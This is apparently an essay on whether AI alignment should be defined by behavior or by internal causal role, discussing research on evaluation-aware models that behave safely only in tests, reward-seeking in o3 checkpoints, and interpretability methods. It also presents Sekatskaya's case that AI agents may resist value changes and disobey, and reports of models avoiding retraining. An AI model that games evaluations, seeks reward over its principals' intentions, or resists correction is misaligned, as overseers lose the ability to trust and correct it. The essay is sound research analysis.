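Millidge also recommends more generally that researchers study the reward and value networks that AI systems learn. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a reward network scores outcomes and a value network estimates how much reward is likely to follow a given situation. Training pushes the system's behavior toward whatever the reward network scores highly, so Millidge treats that network as essentially defining the system's values. Ryle would not have looked for such a hidden cause. Millidge identifies an internal component by what it responds to and how it shapes the rest of the system, which is much closer to functionalism than to behaviorism.

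His proposal assumes that a deceptive system must have a value function for its secret goals somewhere inside it, but a network's goals may not be located in a separate part that researchers can find and test. Christiano's warning about evolution also applies, because a system could end up pursuing something other than what the reward network scored highly.

Testing the parts could also repeat the original problem on a smaller scale, since a part may behave well on the inputs researchers try and badly on others. An essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a stricter approach for dealing with deception. Its author does not want to trust the input-output behavior of a model's components any more than that of the whole model. A hundred samples from a complicated part are not enough to establish its average behavior.

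### Programs that agree on every test

Dovetail's researchers give a general reason for this distrust. They distinguish a system's behavior, the actions it takes in response to what it observes, from its structure, the mechanism that produces those actions. A system that behaves one way on some inputs may behave differently on others, but its structure determines everything it could do. The group is mainly concerned with systems that have the structure of an agent, because it expects them to keep acting like agents in new situations.

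One of their examples is sorting a list. Quicksort splits the list around a chosen item and then sorts each part, while bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighboring items that are in the wrong order. Both always produce the same sorted list. The example shows that structure and behavior are different, but not why the difference matters, since the user gets the right list either way.

The difference matters more when programs agree only on the inputs someone has tried. Suppose a program stores the sorted version of every list of up to ten small whole numbers and returns any longer list unchanged. A tester who tries only those short lists can't tell it from quicksort. A programmer who reads the code will see that only quicksort can sort a list of a thousand numbers.

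But the programmer needs to read all of the code, because one extra line in quicksort could make it fail on any list that contains the number 7,301. Similarly, researchers who find a mechanism that implements good intentions in a neural network have not ruled out another mechanism that sometimes overrides it.

Behavioral testers would benefit if behavior revealed structure. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* states the conjecture that a system with agent-like behavior probably has agent-like structure. Scott Garrabrant wrote about the idea in 2019, and John Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on it. An obvious objection is that a giant look-up table, like Block's conversation machine, could store an agent's every response without having an agent's structure. Garrabrant replied that producing such a table might require something with the structure of an agent.

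No one has proved the conjecture. Alex Altair ran a project in 2024 to look for a theorem, but according to *Towards a Formalization of the Agent Structure Problem*, the project was too short to find and prove one. In the discussion of *When does external behaviour imply internal structure*, one commenter argued that a table, a set of rules and a model of the world are all equivalent if they are complex enough. If so, it is hard to see how behavior alone could distinguish them. Another participant replied that tests in enough environments would leave only a couple of possible structures. Even a proof would show only that a system is pursuing some goal, and a system with a terrible goal can have the same general structure as one with a good goal.

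### What finite tests can show

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) states the argument about untested inputs mathematically. An interaction history is a sequence of observations and actions, such as a conversation. An evaluation regime E, such as a benchmark, covers only a finite subset H_E of the set H of all possible histories. An alignment hypothesis θ specifies how a system behaves across all of H, perhaps because of its goals or rules.

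The system may also receive a signal z, such as wording typical of benchmarks, that gives some information about whether it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro calls a system "evaluation-aware" if its behavior depends on such a signal, whether or not it recognizes that it is being tested.

Each hypothesis assigns a probability, P_θ(D), to every set of results D that the tests could produce. The indistinguishability set of a hypothesis θ\* contains every hypothesis that assigns the same probabilities as θ\* does:

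I(E, θ\*) = {θ : P_θ(D) = P_θ\*(D) for every possible set of test results D}

A system might behave safely everywhere, or it might behave safely only in tests. Both hypotheses predict safe behavior in tests, so no score or statistical analysis of the test results can show which one is true.

The theorem has three assumptions:

1. Testers observe behavior only on the finite set H_E.
2. The possible hypotheses include some on which behavior depends on z.
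3. Two different hypotheses agree about behavior on H_E but disagree somewhere outside it.

No behavioral test under E can therefore tell these two hypotheses apart. The probability of a tested conversation is the product of the probabilities of each message from the tester and each reply from the system, averaged over the possible values of z. The tester's messages have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, and by assumption so do the replies. The products are equal, so any score computed from the conversations has the same distribution under both hypotheses.

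In a simulation that illustrates the result, an agent has to cross a ten-by-ten grid without falling into lava. Guardrails always surround a bridge in the test layouts, but they are present only half the time in simulated real use. A careful agent avoids the lava in both settings. A second agent also tries to save steps, and takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs for each agent, the careful agent failed 9 times and the second failed 8 times. In 100,000 runs of simulated real use, the careful agent failed 24 times and the second failed 48,381 times.

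The theorem applies equally to an agent that isn't scheming but simply needs guardrails to find its way. Such an agent could pass the same tests and fail in the same places.

The mathematics is very simple, and the third assumption comes close to containing the conclusion. The proof doesn't need the signal z, because two hypotheses can agree on the finitely many histories tested and differ on others. The signal matters in practice because, if a system can recognize a style of test, running more tests in that style won't reveal how it behaves outside them.

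Some people object that training favors simple solutions, and that behaving well everywhere is simpler than behaving well only in tests. Millidge makes a similar point about values. Infinitely many reward functions fit any training data, just as infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, but a learner that penalizes complexity rules out most of them. Santos-Grueiro responds by pointing to a small language model he produced with ordinary methods, which switches its behavior on cue. The model shows that such systems can exist, but because he built it deliberately, it is little evidence of how often they would arise by accident.

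He also derives a limit on how far behavior in tests can differ from behavior in real use. Let V be the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any set of actions, and let I be the information that the system's observations carry about which situation it is in. If the two situations are equally likely beforehand, then V ≤ √(2I). If tests look exactly like real use, I is zero and the system must behave the same way in both. But if the observations carry only 0.02 nats, compared with about 0.69 for a fair coin toss, the bound still allows V to be as high as 0.2.

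Tests can find failures and measure performance under the conditions they cover. Santos-Grueiro does not conclude that tests are useless or that well-behaved systems are deceptive. He proposes recording a system's activations along with its replies to learn more, since hypotheses that predict the same replies may predict different activations.

This would help only to a limited extent. Quicksort and bubble sort also differ internally, so an internal difference does not by itself show that either of two systems is misaligned. The same proof applies to activations if the two hypotheses predict the same activations on every tested history. A recording of those activations would miss a rule that leaves no trace until its cue appears, and researchers would have to find the rule in the weights. Santos-Grueiro himself calls it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to robust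 alignment rather than to a superficial shortcut.

### Good behavior on every possible input

The theorem limits the evidence that tests provide, but it does not refute someone who defines alignment as acceptable output on all possible inputs. Each hypothesis in the theorem is a claim about behavior on every history, and the two that tests cannot distinguish predict different behavior on some histories. A behaviorist can therefore agree that one describes an aligned system, that the other doesn't, and that the tests don't show which is true, just as Ryle could say that a glass is brittle even if nobody ever strikes it.

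Nobody could check whether a system meets this definition by testing every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^5000 possible strings of a thousand words. This makes the definition hard to apply, but it could still be correct.

A real counterexample would be two systems that give the same outputs on all possible inputs, although only one is aligned. The unaligned one could be an AI version of Block's perfect actors, a system that hates its users but whose hatred would never affect its behavior in any situation. Many people would hesitate to call this system aligned. A behaviorist can reply that hatred with no possible effect on behavior is nothing to worry about, and intuitions about such a strange case are too weak to settle the matter.

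A better reason to look inside is that developers retrain their systems, connect them to new tools and reuse parts of them elsewhere. Two systems that give the same output for every input today might react very differently to the same change. The Satan machine, for example, would become dangerous if an engineer removed the step that reverses Satan's preferences, whereas an ordinary helpful system has no such step to remove. A behaviorist could expand the definition to cover behavior after every possible modification, but a modification changes the system's internals, so the definition would no longer be only about inputs and outputs.

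### Harm comes from actions

The best argument for the behavioral definition is that AI systems help or harm people through what they do. If a system recommends the wrong dose of a drug, its good intentions don't help the patient. A malicious thought that never influences an action harms no user. Under a motivational definition, developers could also excuse a harmful product by calling it aligned because it had good intentions.

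People who care about motives can accept nearly all of this and reply that the most important actions are ones nobody has seen yet. Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the fundamental problem "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI system may someday have a chance to go rogue with catastrophic results. Developers need it to refuse, but they cannot safely test this by giving it a real chance. They can ask the system what it would do, but its answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act with real tools. They therefore need to know why it behaves well in ordinary situations and whether that reason would still apply in the dangerous one.

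The same is true of people. Suppose two nurses treat their patients equally well under supervision, one because she cares about them and the other because she is afraid of losing her job. A hospital that wants to leave one of them alone on the night shift has good reason to find out which one cares about the patients, even if its only concern is how they are treated.

A behaviorist can accept this too, and use internal states as evidence while still defining alignment by outputs. But under that definition, alignment can't explain why a system behaves well. If "aligned" just means that a system behaves well in every situation, saying that it behaved well because it is aligned gives no reason to expect good behavior in the next situation. Saying that it behaved well because it is trying to help does give a reason, but only if someone can say what trying consists of in a neural network.

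## What would a definition of alignment by causal role say?

A theorist could define "trying to help" by the method Lewis used for "pain", starting from generalizations about how a helpful system works. Jackson and Pettit extend this method to moral terms in *Moral Functionalism*. On their view, a term such as "morally right" gets its meaning from its place in "folk morality", the moral counterpart of common-sense psychology, and an act is right if it has whatever property plays the "morally right" role in that theory. There is no folk theory of alignment, so someone has to write a theory before defining "aligned" this way.

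The following definition uses a Ramsey sentence to express Christiano's idea of an assistant that is trying to do what its operator wants. Neither Christiano nor Lewis proposed this definition.

### Five generalizations

A system's principals are the people it is supposed to serve, such as its users or its developers. A short theory of an aligned system might contain five generalizations, in which "goal", "beliefs" and "choice" name internal states:

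1. The principals' words and actions cause the system's goal to vary with what they want.
2. When the principals correct the system, the correction changes its goal, and the system does nothing to prevent this.
3. Observations cause the system's beliefs about its situation and about what its actions would lead to.
4. The goal and the beliefs together cause a choice of whichever action would, according to the beliefs, achieve the goal. The choice causes the action.
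5. No other state can change the choice or stop it from causing the action, even when the principals are not watching.

Let T be the conjunction of all five, with x in place of "goal", y in place of "beliefs" and z in place of "choice". The definition is then:

A system is aligned if and only if ∃x∃y∃z T[x, y, z]

Under this definition, a system is aligned if it has three states, x, y and z, such that the principals' wishes shape x, observations shape y, x and y together produce z, z produces the action, and nothing else interferes. The definition leaves open what these states are made of and where in the system they are.

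On this definition, the assistant who bought apples for a boss who prefers oranges is aligned. His record of the boss's tastes was wrong, but it came from evidence about what the boss wanted, and it would change if the boss corrected him. A system that obeys its users only until it gets access to more computers is not aligned, even if it never gets that access, because a different internal state would control its behavior if it did.

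The definition still contains the word "want", referring to what the principals want. Lewis's method permits this because it requires removing only the terms being defined. But anything unclear about what people want makes the definition unclear too.

The fifth generalization is also harder to establish than anything in Block's theory of pain. A researcher can show that pin pricks cause some state by finding one such state, but to show that no other state interferes with a network's choices, she has to rule out every other state in the network.

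### Three assistants

A toy example shows what the definition adds to a behavioral one. A user wants either *a* or *b*, and the input either looks like a test or does not, so there are four possible inputs. Assistant 1 acts on its record of what the user wants. Assistant 2 does the same when the input looks like a test, and otherwise always does *a*. Assistant 3 does whatever it estimates will earn a reward, and that is what the user wants on all four inputs.

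| User wants | Looks like a test? | Assistant 1 | Assistant 2 | Assistant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | a | a | a |
| b | Yes | b | b | b |
| a | No | a | a | a |
| b | No | b | a | b |

All three assistants pass every test that looks like a test. Assistant 2 fails on only one of the four inputs, so even a disguised test won't reveal the problem if the user in it wants *a*. Someone with the whole table can rule out Assistant 2 without looking inside it, but can't tell Assistants 1 and 3 apart, because their columns are identical.

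Suppose Assistants 1 and 3 each contain two memory cells. The wish cell records what the user wants, and the reward cell records which answer will probably earn a reward. In both assistants the wish cell sets the reward cell, because the people who score answers have always rewarded giving users what they want. In Assistant 1 the wish cell also sets the answer, and the reward cell has no effect on it, whereas in Assistant 3 the reward cell sets the answer.

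Reading the cells doesn't help, since on every input both cells contain whatever the user wants, in both assistants. An engineer has to change a cell and see what happens. These are the results when the user wants a:

| Change | Assistant 1 | Assistant 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | a | a |
| Set the wish cell to b and let the reward cell follow | b | b |
| Set the reward cell to b | a | b |
| Set the wish cell to b and hold the reward cell at a | b | a |

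The engineer has to make the wish cell and the reward cell conflict, because in Assistant 3 a change to the wish cell alone still reaches the answer through the reward cell.

Assistant 1 fits the definition, as far as such a simple machine can, with its wish cell as x. The fifth generalization excludes the wish cell in Assistant 3. That cell varies with the user's wishes and causes the answer by way of the reward cell, but the reward cell can change the answer while the wish cell stays the same.

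The reward cell in Assistant 3 is harder to rule out as x. It sets the answer, and it varies with the user's wishes as long as the scorers reward granting them. If the first generalization has to hold only under present conditions, the reward cell qualifies as x and Assistant 3 counts as aligned. To exclude Assistant 3, the theorist has to require that x would still vary with the user's wishes if the rewards changed.

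### When the rewards change

Assistants 1 and 3 behave the same toward users as long as the four inputs and the scoring stay as they are. But suppose the company starts rewarding a every time, perhaps because a is cheaper to produce. Assistant 1 goes on giving b to users who want b, while Assistant 3 gives them a as soon as its reward cell registers the new scoring, without any rewiring. Enough retraining on the new scores might eventually rewire Assistant 1 to do the same.

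In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found something similar in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, which are copies saved at different points in its training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. This defines a form of misalignment by its causal role. They point out that a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions give identical outputs whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

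To separate the two, the researchers changed the models' beliefs by training two copies of the same checkpoint on large sets of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt, which would have been easier, because models sometimes recognize such a statement as a trap and act on what they think the evaluator wants.

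The documents had to describe two parties that disagreed, for the same reason that the engineer has to make the two cells disagree. In early trials the researchers changed the models' beliefs about one party at a time, and the models drew conclusions about the others. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law favored a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must favor that style too, and adopted it.

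Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. If R is the rate of broken promises, the measurement is:

R(grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty) − R(grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing)

The rates were 87% and 9% for a late checkpoint (a gap of 78 percentage points) and 40% and 24% for an earlier one (a gap of 16 points). The late checkpoint therefore behaved much more like Assistant 3. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to prefer the grader's coding style over a user's or developer's also rose during training.

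To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please. The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so these rates don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The researchers also limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested.

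They expect reward-seeking to be hard to train away. A model that correctly predicts what the grader wants gets a high score, so training has nothing to penalize. If developers punish the misbehavior they catch, they may only teach the model a new fact about what earns a reward. In the toy example, this would change the contents of the reward cell but leave the cell in control of the answer.

### Whose theory of alignment?

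Like Lewis, the theorist could take the generalizations from common sense. Most people would agree that someone who is trying to help you asks when she is unsure what you want, admits her mistakes, and behaves the same way whether or not you are watching. Such platitudes are easy to understand and don't depend on any theory of neural networks.

But some of them may be false of networks. People usually learn what others want by asking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that functionalists already disagree about what a person believes when her sincere statements conflict with her behavior. The problem is worse with a language model, because training shapes its statements about itself as well as its other outputs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) is somewhat encouraging, since it found that the probabilities models state are relatively good measures of their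 beliefs, especially in highly capable models. However, a system can report probabilities accurately and still misreport its goals.

The alternative is to take the roles from research, as psychofunctionalists do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) shows that this choice can affect whether language agents, which combine a language model with a written memory of observations and plans, count as having beliefs and desires. The paper concludes that they meet Fodor's conditions for having both, because the sentences in that memory can be true or false and directly affect what the agent does. A functionalist who defines the roles by dispositions to think and behave would agree. A psychofunctionalist might not, because a language agent's internal workings are so unlike a person's. If the definition of alignment took its roles from human psychology, perhaps no AI system could satisfy it, however well the system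 served its principals.

The five generalizations are coarse enough to avoid that chauvinism, but they are liberal instead. A thermostat satisfies the definition, although nobody thinks it is trying to help. Its owner turns the dial, so the setting varies with the temperature she wants, and she can correct it by turning the dial again. A sensor produces a reading, the setting and the reading together switch the heater on or off, and nothing else interferes. A defender could accept this result, since an aligned tool need not have a mind. She could also demand more of the beliefs, for example that they include predictions about people, but she would then have to explain where to draw the line.

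Interpretationists, another school of philosophers, reject inner roles altogether. On their view, as *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* describes it, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. An interpretationist who looks only at the four inputs can't decide what Assistant 3 wants, because "it wants to please the user" and "it wants the reward" predict the same answers. She can decide by asking what it would do if its beliefs about the reward changed, the comparison Højmark and colleagues made with o3. She and the functionalist would disagree more seriously about a machine that uses Block's stored table of replies. If a set of goals predicted everything the machine says, as it might, she would attribute those goals to it, but the functionalist would not, because the machine contains no state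 that plays the role of a goal.

### One role in two networks

Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs with the same data can produce networks that work differently inside. Suppose an engineer trains Assistant 1 as a neural network in two separate runs. In one network, a small group of activations in an early layer does the job of the wish cell, while in the other, activations across many layers do it together.

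If "aligned" refers to the role, both networks are aligned in the same sense. If it refers to the realizer, alignment is one state in the first network and a different state in the second, as Lewis thought pain was one state in people and another in Martians. People mostly use the word to compare systems, including those with different designs, so the definition has to be about the role.

An engineer who wants to monitor or edit the state needs to find its realizer, the activations that fill the causal role in a particular network, because she can measure only activations. A detector that works on one network may find nothing in another, but that would not show that the second network is misaligned. Retraining may also move the role to different activations in the same network, and the detector would then stop working.

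The realizer is also more useful for explaining behavior. The fifth generalization already covers situations where nobody is watching, so citing the role does little to explain why a system behaved well when unobserved. The engineer learns more if someone identifies the activations that recorded the user's wish and shows that they produced the answer.

### How much of the role is enough?

Lewis allowed a state to count as pain if it satisfied most of the theory. That standard would be dangerous in a definition of alignment, which has to require all five generalizations. Assistant 2 has a record of what the user wants, and the record controls its answer whenever the input looks like a test. If four generalizations were enough, a theorist could call Assistant 2 aligned and treat its behavior outside tests as the one permitted exception.

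Taken strictly, though, the fifth generalization may exclude every system anyone will ever build. A large network has an enormous number of possible internal states, and some strange input will probably produce one that interferes with its choices. People would fail too, since even a devoted nurse can make a bad decision when she is exhausted.

A definition could relax the requirement by making alignment a matter of degree and relative to a range of situations. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking this way, because the same model might reason about its grader in coding tasks but not in ordinary chat. An engineer could then say that a system is highly aligned when answering customers' questions, without claiming anything about what it would do with access to a bank account.

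A degree can be misleading if it is only an average. Suppose another state interferes with a system's choices once in a million conversations. This may be harmless if it produces a clumsy sentence, but disastrous if it happens exactly when the system has a chance to disable its monitoring. The theorist would have to weight failures by how much harm they could do, and she could not derive those weights from any amount of information about causal roles.

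### Do the motives have to be humanlike?

Shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote an essay on how far an AI system's motives could differ from human ones without making the system unsafe. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training will give AI systems a tangle of alien drives, and that these drives will lead to good behavior in training but to catastrophe once the systems are powerful. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the drives will be alien but denies that catastrophe follows.

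He imagines two systems that both behave honestly in training, without faking. Honesty motivates one, and a slightly different concept, "schmonesty", motivates the other. Schmonesty recommends the same actions as honesty in training, but not in every possible case. The second system is still safe if the two concepts also agree in the situations where it could do serious damage. Similarly, we can trust two honest people even if they disagree about whether some far-fetched act would be a lie. Image classifiers, too, recognize cats reliably enough for many purposes, even though changes too slight for a person to notice can fool them.

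Carlsmith's argument depends on how the motive affects the system's choices. A system might use honesty as a filter, rejecting dishonest options and choosing among the rest on other grounds. A slightly wrong concept, such as schmonesty, is often good enough for this, just as a classifier with a slightly wrong concept of a cat can sort most photographs correctly. But a system that tried to bring about the most honest world possible would search for extreme cases, where honesty and schmonesty are more likely to differ.

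Carlsmith wants systems to treat instructions in a similar way, by checking whether an action follows their instructions now. If a system instead tried to maximize how often it follows instructions over its lifetime, it would have a reason to resist being shut down. The fourth generalization is too vague to distinguish these cases, because a system can "achieve the goal" in either way. A theorist who agrees with Carlsmith could rewrite the generalization so that the system first rejects every action that breaks its instructions.

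Such a rule describes a pattern of causes and does not require human concepts, so a definition by causal role can allow for alien minds. It would also need some flexibility about how much weight prohibitions carry. Carlsmith doubts that absolute prohibitions would work, because a system that could never risk breaking one might be too cautious to be useful. But if a prohibition carries too little weight, the advantages of seeking power could outweigh it.

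Carlsmith judges how humanlike a system is by its overall behavior, and he thinks safety depends on how it behaves on the dangerous inputs it will actually receive. That brings him closer to a behavioral definition than to a functional one. But he concedes that alien motives make it harder to predict what a system will do in a new situation, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people. An engineer who discovers that a system is motivated by schmonesty knows that it will depart from honesty in some situations, but she doesn't yet know which ones.

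### Reading values from a brain

The most detailed precedent for using functionalism in alignment is June Ku's MetaEthical.AI (2019). *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* presents it as a complete ethical goal function for an AI system, written in computer code. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including every adult human brain.

The procedure first finds the decision algorithm that each brain carries out, which describes the person in terms of degrees of belief and preferences. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* requires a translation map, a function that pairs each state of the brain with a state of the algorithm. Letting the brain run and then translating the result must always yield the same decision as translating the brain's present state and then letting the algorithm run. Several algorithms might meet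 this requirement, so Ku prefers those that summarize the brain's workings compactly and that make the person's beliefs coherent and her choices rational.

People make mistakes about what to value, so Ku does not adopt the preferences found in this way unchanged. The procedure simulates many ways a person might develop. It gives more weight to those that are likely, that lead her to decide better by her own standards, and that leave her recognizably the same agent. A social welfare function, a rule for combining many people's preferences into one ranking, then produces the AI system's goal.

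One reader doubted that anyone knew how to compute a step such as mapping a brain to "its rational self's values". Ku answered that only one ingredient, a measure of complexity, is strictly uncomputable and that an approximation could replace it, but conceded that the rest might take an absurdly long time to run. Another reader objected that one person's bias may be another person's taste. Ku replied that a change in someone's values is a distortion if it comes from anything other than her own standards for deciding what to value. This allows different people to have different standards, but it assumes that a person's standards are stable enough to identify from her brain.

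Ku therefore uses causal roles to define what *people* want, the word that the five generalizations leave undefined. The proposal specifies a goal that developers should give an AI system. It does not define when the system is aligned, and a network trained on that goal might end up with a different one. A researcher could try to apply the method to the network instead, looking for the decision algorithm it carries out. However, Ku's preference for coherent and rational interpretations seems better suited to people than to a network that may contain several conflicting mechanisms.

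### Functionalism about AI minds

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, applies functionalism to AI systems themselves. She adopts Lewis's version, which allows an AI system to have beliefs, and sets consciousness aside. She defines self-preservation by its role, as having internal states that lead the system to act in ways that require it to continue as it is. Her account of agency also includes the ability to start actions, respond to reasons and keep a stable personality over time.

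Sekatskaya claims that current language models already value self-preservation. Part of her evidence is a study that found signs of "threat" and "survival" in a model's internal states after it received a shutdown notice. By her own standard this evidence is incomplete, because the state must not only register a threat but also lead the model to protect itself. She also cites experiments in which a model acted to avoid having its values retrained. These are closer to what she needs, though a system can protect its values without caring about its survival.

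She uses functionalism to identify which systems are agents, but her account of alignment does not use causal roles in the same way. Alignment depends on whether those agents have good reasons to cooperate. She distinguishes three routes to it: people can force a system to comply, the system can arrive at human values by itself, or both sides can accept a contract that benefits them. She argues that force gives a capable system a reason to fake compliance, and she recommends the contract.

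Sekatskaya contrasts a system that complies under threat with one that wholeheartedly identifies with its values, and the two could behave identically for a long time. A functionalist could try to describe this contrast as a difference in causal roles. The resulting definition would conflict with the second generalization, on which an aligned system lets its principals change its goal. Sekatskaya regards changing an advanced agent's values without its consent as manipulation, and she thinks that if there are objective moral truths, an agent that discovered them would have a duty to disobey immoral demands. A functionalist who agreed with her could drop the second generalization, but the principals would then lose their means of correcting a system whose moral views were wrong.

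## How can interpretability test whether an internal state plays a given causal role?

The engineer who compared Assistants 1 and 3 knew which memory cell held the user's wish and which held the expected reward. A trained neural network has no labeled cells, so researchers have to find out which activations, if any, play the role that a definition describes. Each layer may contain thousands of them. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal computations. Some of its methods only read the activations, while others change them and record the effects.

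### Reading activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. To test whether the activations contain information about what the user wants, a researcher could run the network on thousands of requests, label each request with what the user wanted, and train a probe to predict the labels from the activations. If the probe then predicts what users want in new requests, the activations contain that information.

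A network doesn't necessarily use a property that a probe can read from its internal states. For example, a probe could read the expected reward perfectly from Assistant 1's reward cell, which has no effect on the answer. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports the same result from controlled tests on synthetic data, where probes extracted a property with high accuracy even though the network did not need it for its task. For this reason, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing as "fundamentally correlational".

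A probe can also succeed because of what it learned during its own training. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check for this that assigns each word an arbitrary label. One probe identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy, but it also predicted the arbitrary labels with 92.8% accuracy, so its first score is weak evidence that the activations encode grammar. A linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the arbitrary labels. This wider gap is much better evidence that the activations encode grammatical information, though it doesn't show that the network uses that information.

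Probes are still useful when detection is enough, for example to raise an alarm. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend probes for early detection and for generating hypotheses to test by other means. They consider it inappropriate to evaluate a model's alignment or safety from probing results.

### Removing, adding and swapping states

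Ablation means removing a state to see what the network does without it. Researchers replace the chosen activations with zeros, with their average over many inputs or with values from an unrelated input. Elazar and colleagues' *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a piece of information instead of a set of units. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, the vector h. If a linear probe detects a property by measuring how far h extends along a direction w, the researcher subtracts that part of h:

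h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Here h·w is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of w's entries. If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 1), then h·w is 7 and ‖w‖² is 2, so the researcher subtracts 3.5 from each entry of h. The result, (−0.5, 0.5), has no component along w.

If the network then performs much worse, it was probably using the information, although the same direction may have carried something else it needed. If its performance stays the same, the network may not have been using the information, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing any ablation with removing the same number of randomly chosen components, since damage anywhere can hurt performance.

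Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations. A researcher might average the activations over requests the model refuses, then subtract the average over requests it grants. If adding the resulting direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, the state along that direction can cause refusals. It may still have little to do with the model's ordinary refusals, because steering can produce a behavior in a way the model doesn't normally produce it.

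An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces part of the network's state on one input, the base, with the corresponding part of its state on another, the source. Suppose the hypothesis is that a group of activations records which of two answers the user wants. If the base user wants *a* and the source user wants *b*, swapping in the source values should change the answer to *b*. If both users want *a*, the swap should not change the answer, however much the requests differ in other ways. This is a more demanding test than steering because the hypothesis predicts both when the answer should change and when it should not.

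### When a simple model describes a network

A functional definition describes several states at once, so researchers need a way to test a whole pattern of causes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state a condition that a network must meet to count as carrying out a given computation. They treat the network and the computation as causal models. Each is a set of variables with a rule that fixes every variable's value from the values of its causes. An intervention overrides a rule, for instance by holding a variable at 1 whatever its causes do. The condition is:

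τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

- L is the detailed system, such as a neural network, and H is the simple model.
- i is an intervention on the network, and L_i is the network after that intervention.
- Run gives the values that all the variables take when the computation runs.
- τ (tau) is the translation map, which turns the network's values into values for the simple model's variables.
- ω (omega) pairs each intervention on the network with an intervention on the simple model.

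A researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the simple model's variables. She can also make the matching intervention on the simple model and run that. If the two results agree for every intervention in the chosen set, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network. June Ku's translation from brains to decision algorithms has to meet a similar requirement.

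The condition fits Lewis's method well. The simple model H serves as the theory, because it specifies states only by their causes and effects. The translation map identifies the realizers. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that a behavioral description is the special case in which H has only an input and an output. In that case, the network meets the condition if it gives the right answer to every input. Adding internal variables to H makes the condition harder to meet.

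### Two pairs of bits

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the condition with a small network that takes four bits as input. Its task is to determine whether the first two bits are related in the same way as the last two. The correct output is 1 if the bits match in both pairs or in neither, and 0 if they match in only one pair. Psychologists have given children and chimpanzees a version of this task with pictures.

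The simple model has two internal variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, and B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches. The answer, C, is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

The network has two hidden layers of four units each. It uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The first hidden layer computes:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

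Let p be h₁ + h₂ and q be h₃ + h₄. Each sum is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it does not. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and the output unit multiplies these by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 before adding them up:

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

The network outputs 1 if y is zero and 0 if y is positive. The last two weights have to be negative because, if they were positive, two mismatched pairs would give a y of 1.98 and the network would wrongly output 0.

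The translation map sets B₁ to 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal, sets B₂ to 1 if h₃ and h₄ are equal, and ignores the second hidden layer. On the input (1,1,1,0), the first hidden layer is (0,0,1,0), so B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0. The value of y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the answer is 0. On the input (1,1,0,0), the first hidden layer is (0,0,0,0). If a researcher copies h₃ and h₄ from this run into the run on (1,1,1,0), the first hidden layer there becomes (0,0,0,0), so y is 0 and the answer is 1. The simple model predicts this answer, because the swap changes B₂ to 1 and B₁ is already 1.

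One success could mean only that these two units push the answer toward 1 whenever they are equal. Making the same swap with other base inputs rules this out:

| Base input | First hidden layer | Answer | Layer after the swap | New answer | Simple model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,0) | (0,0,1,0) | 0 | (0,0,0,0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0,1,0) | (1,0,1,0) | 1 | (1,0,0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0,1,1) | (1,0,0,0) | 0 | (1,0,0,0) | 0 | 0 |

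In the second row, the same swap changes the answer from 1 to 0 because the first pair does not match. The effect of B₂ therefore depends on B₁, so a definition of B₂'s role has to include B₁.

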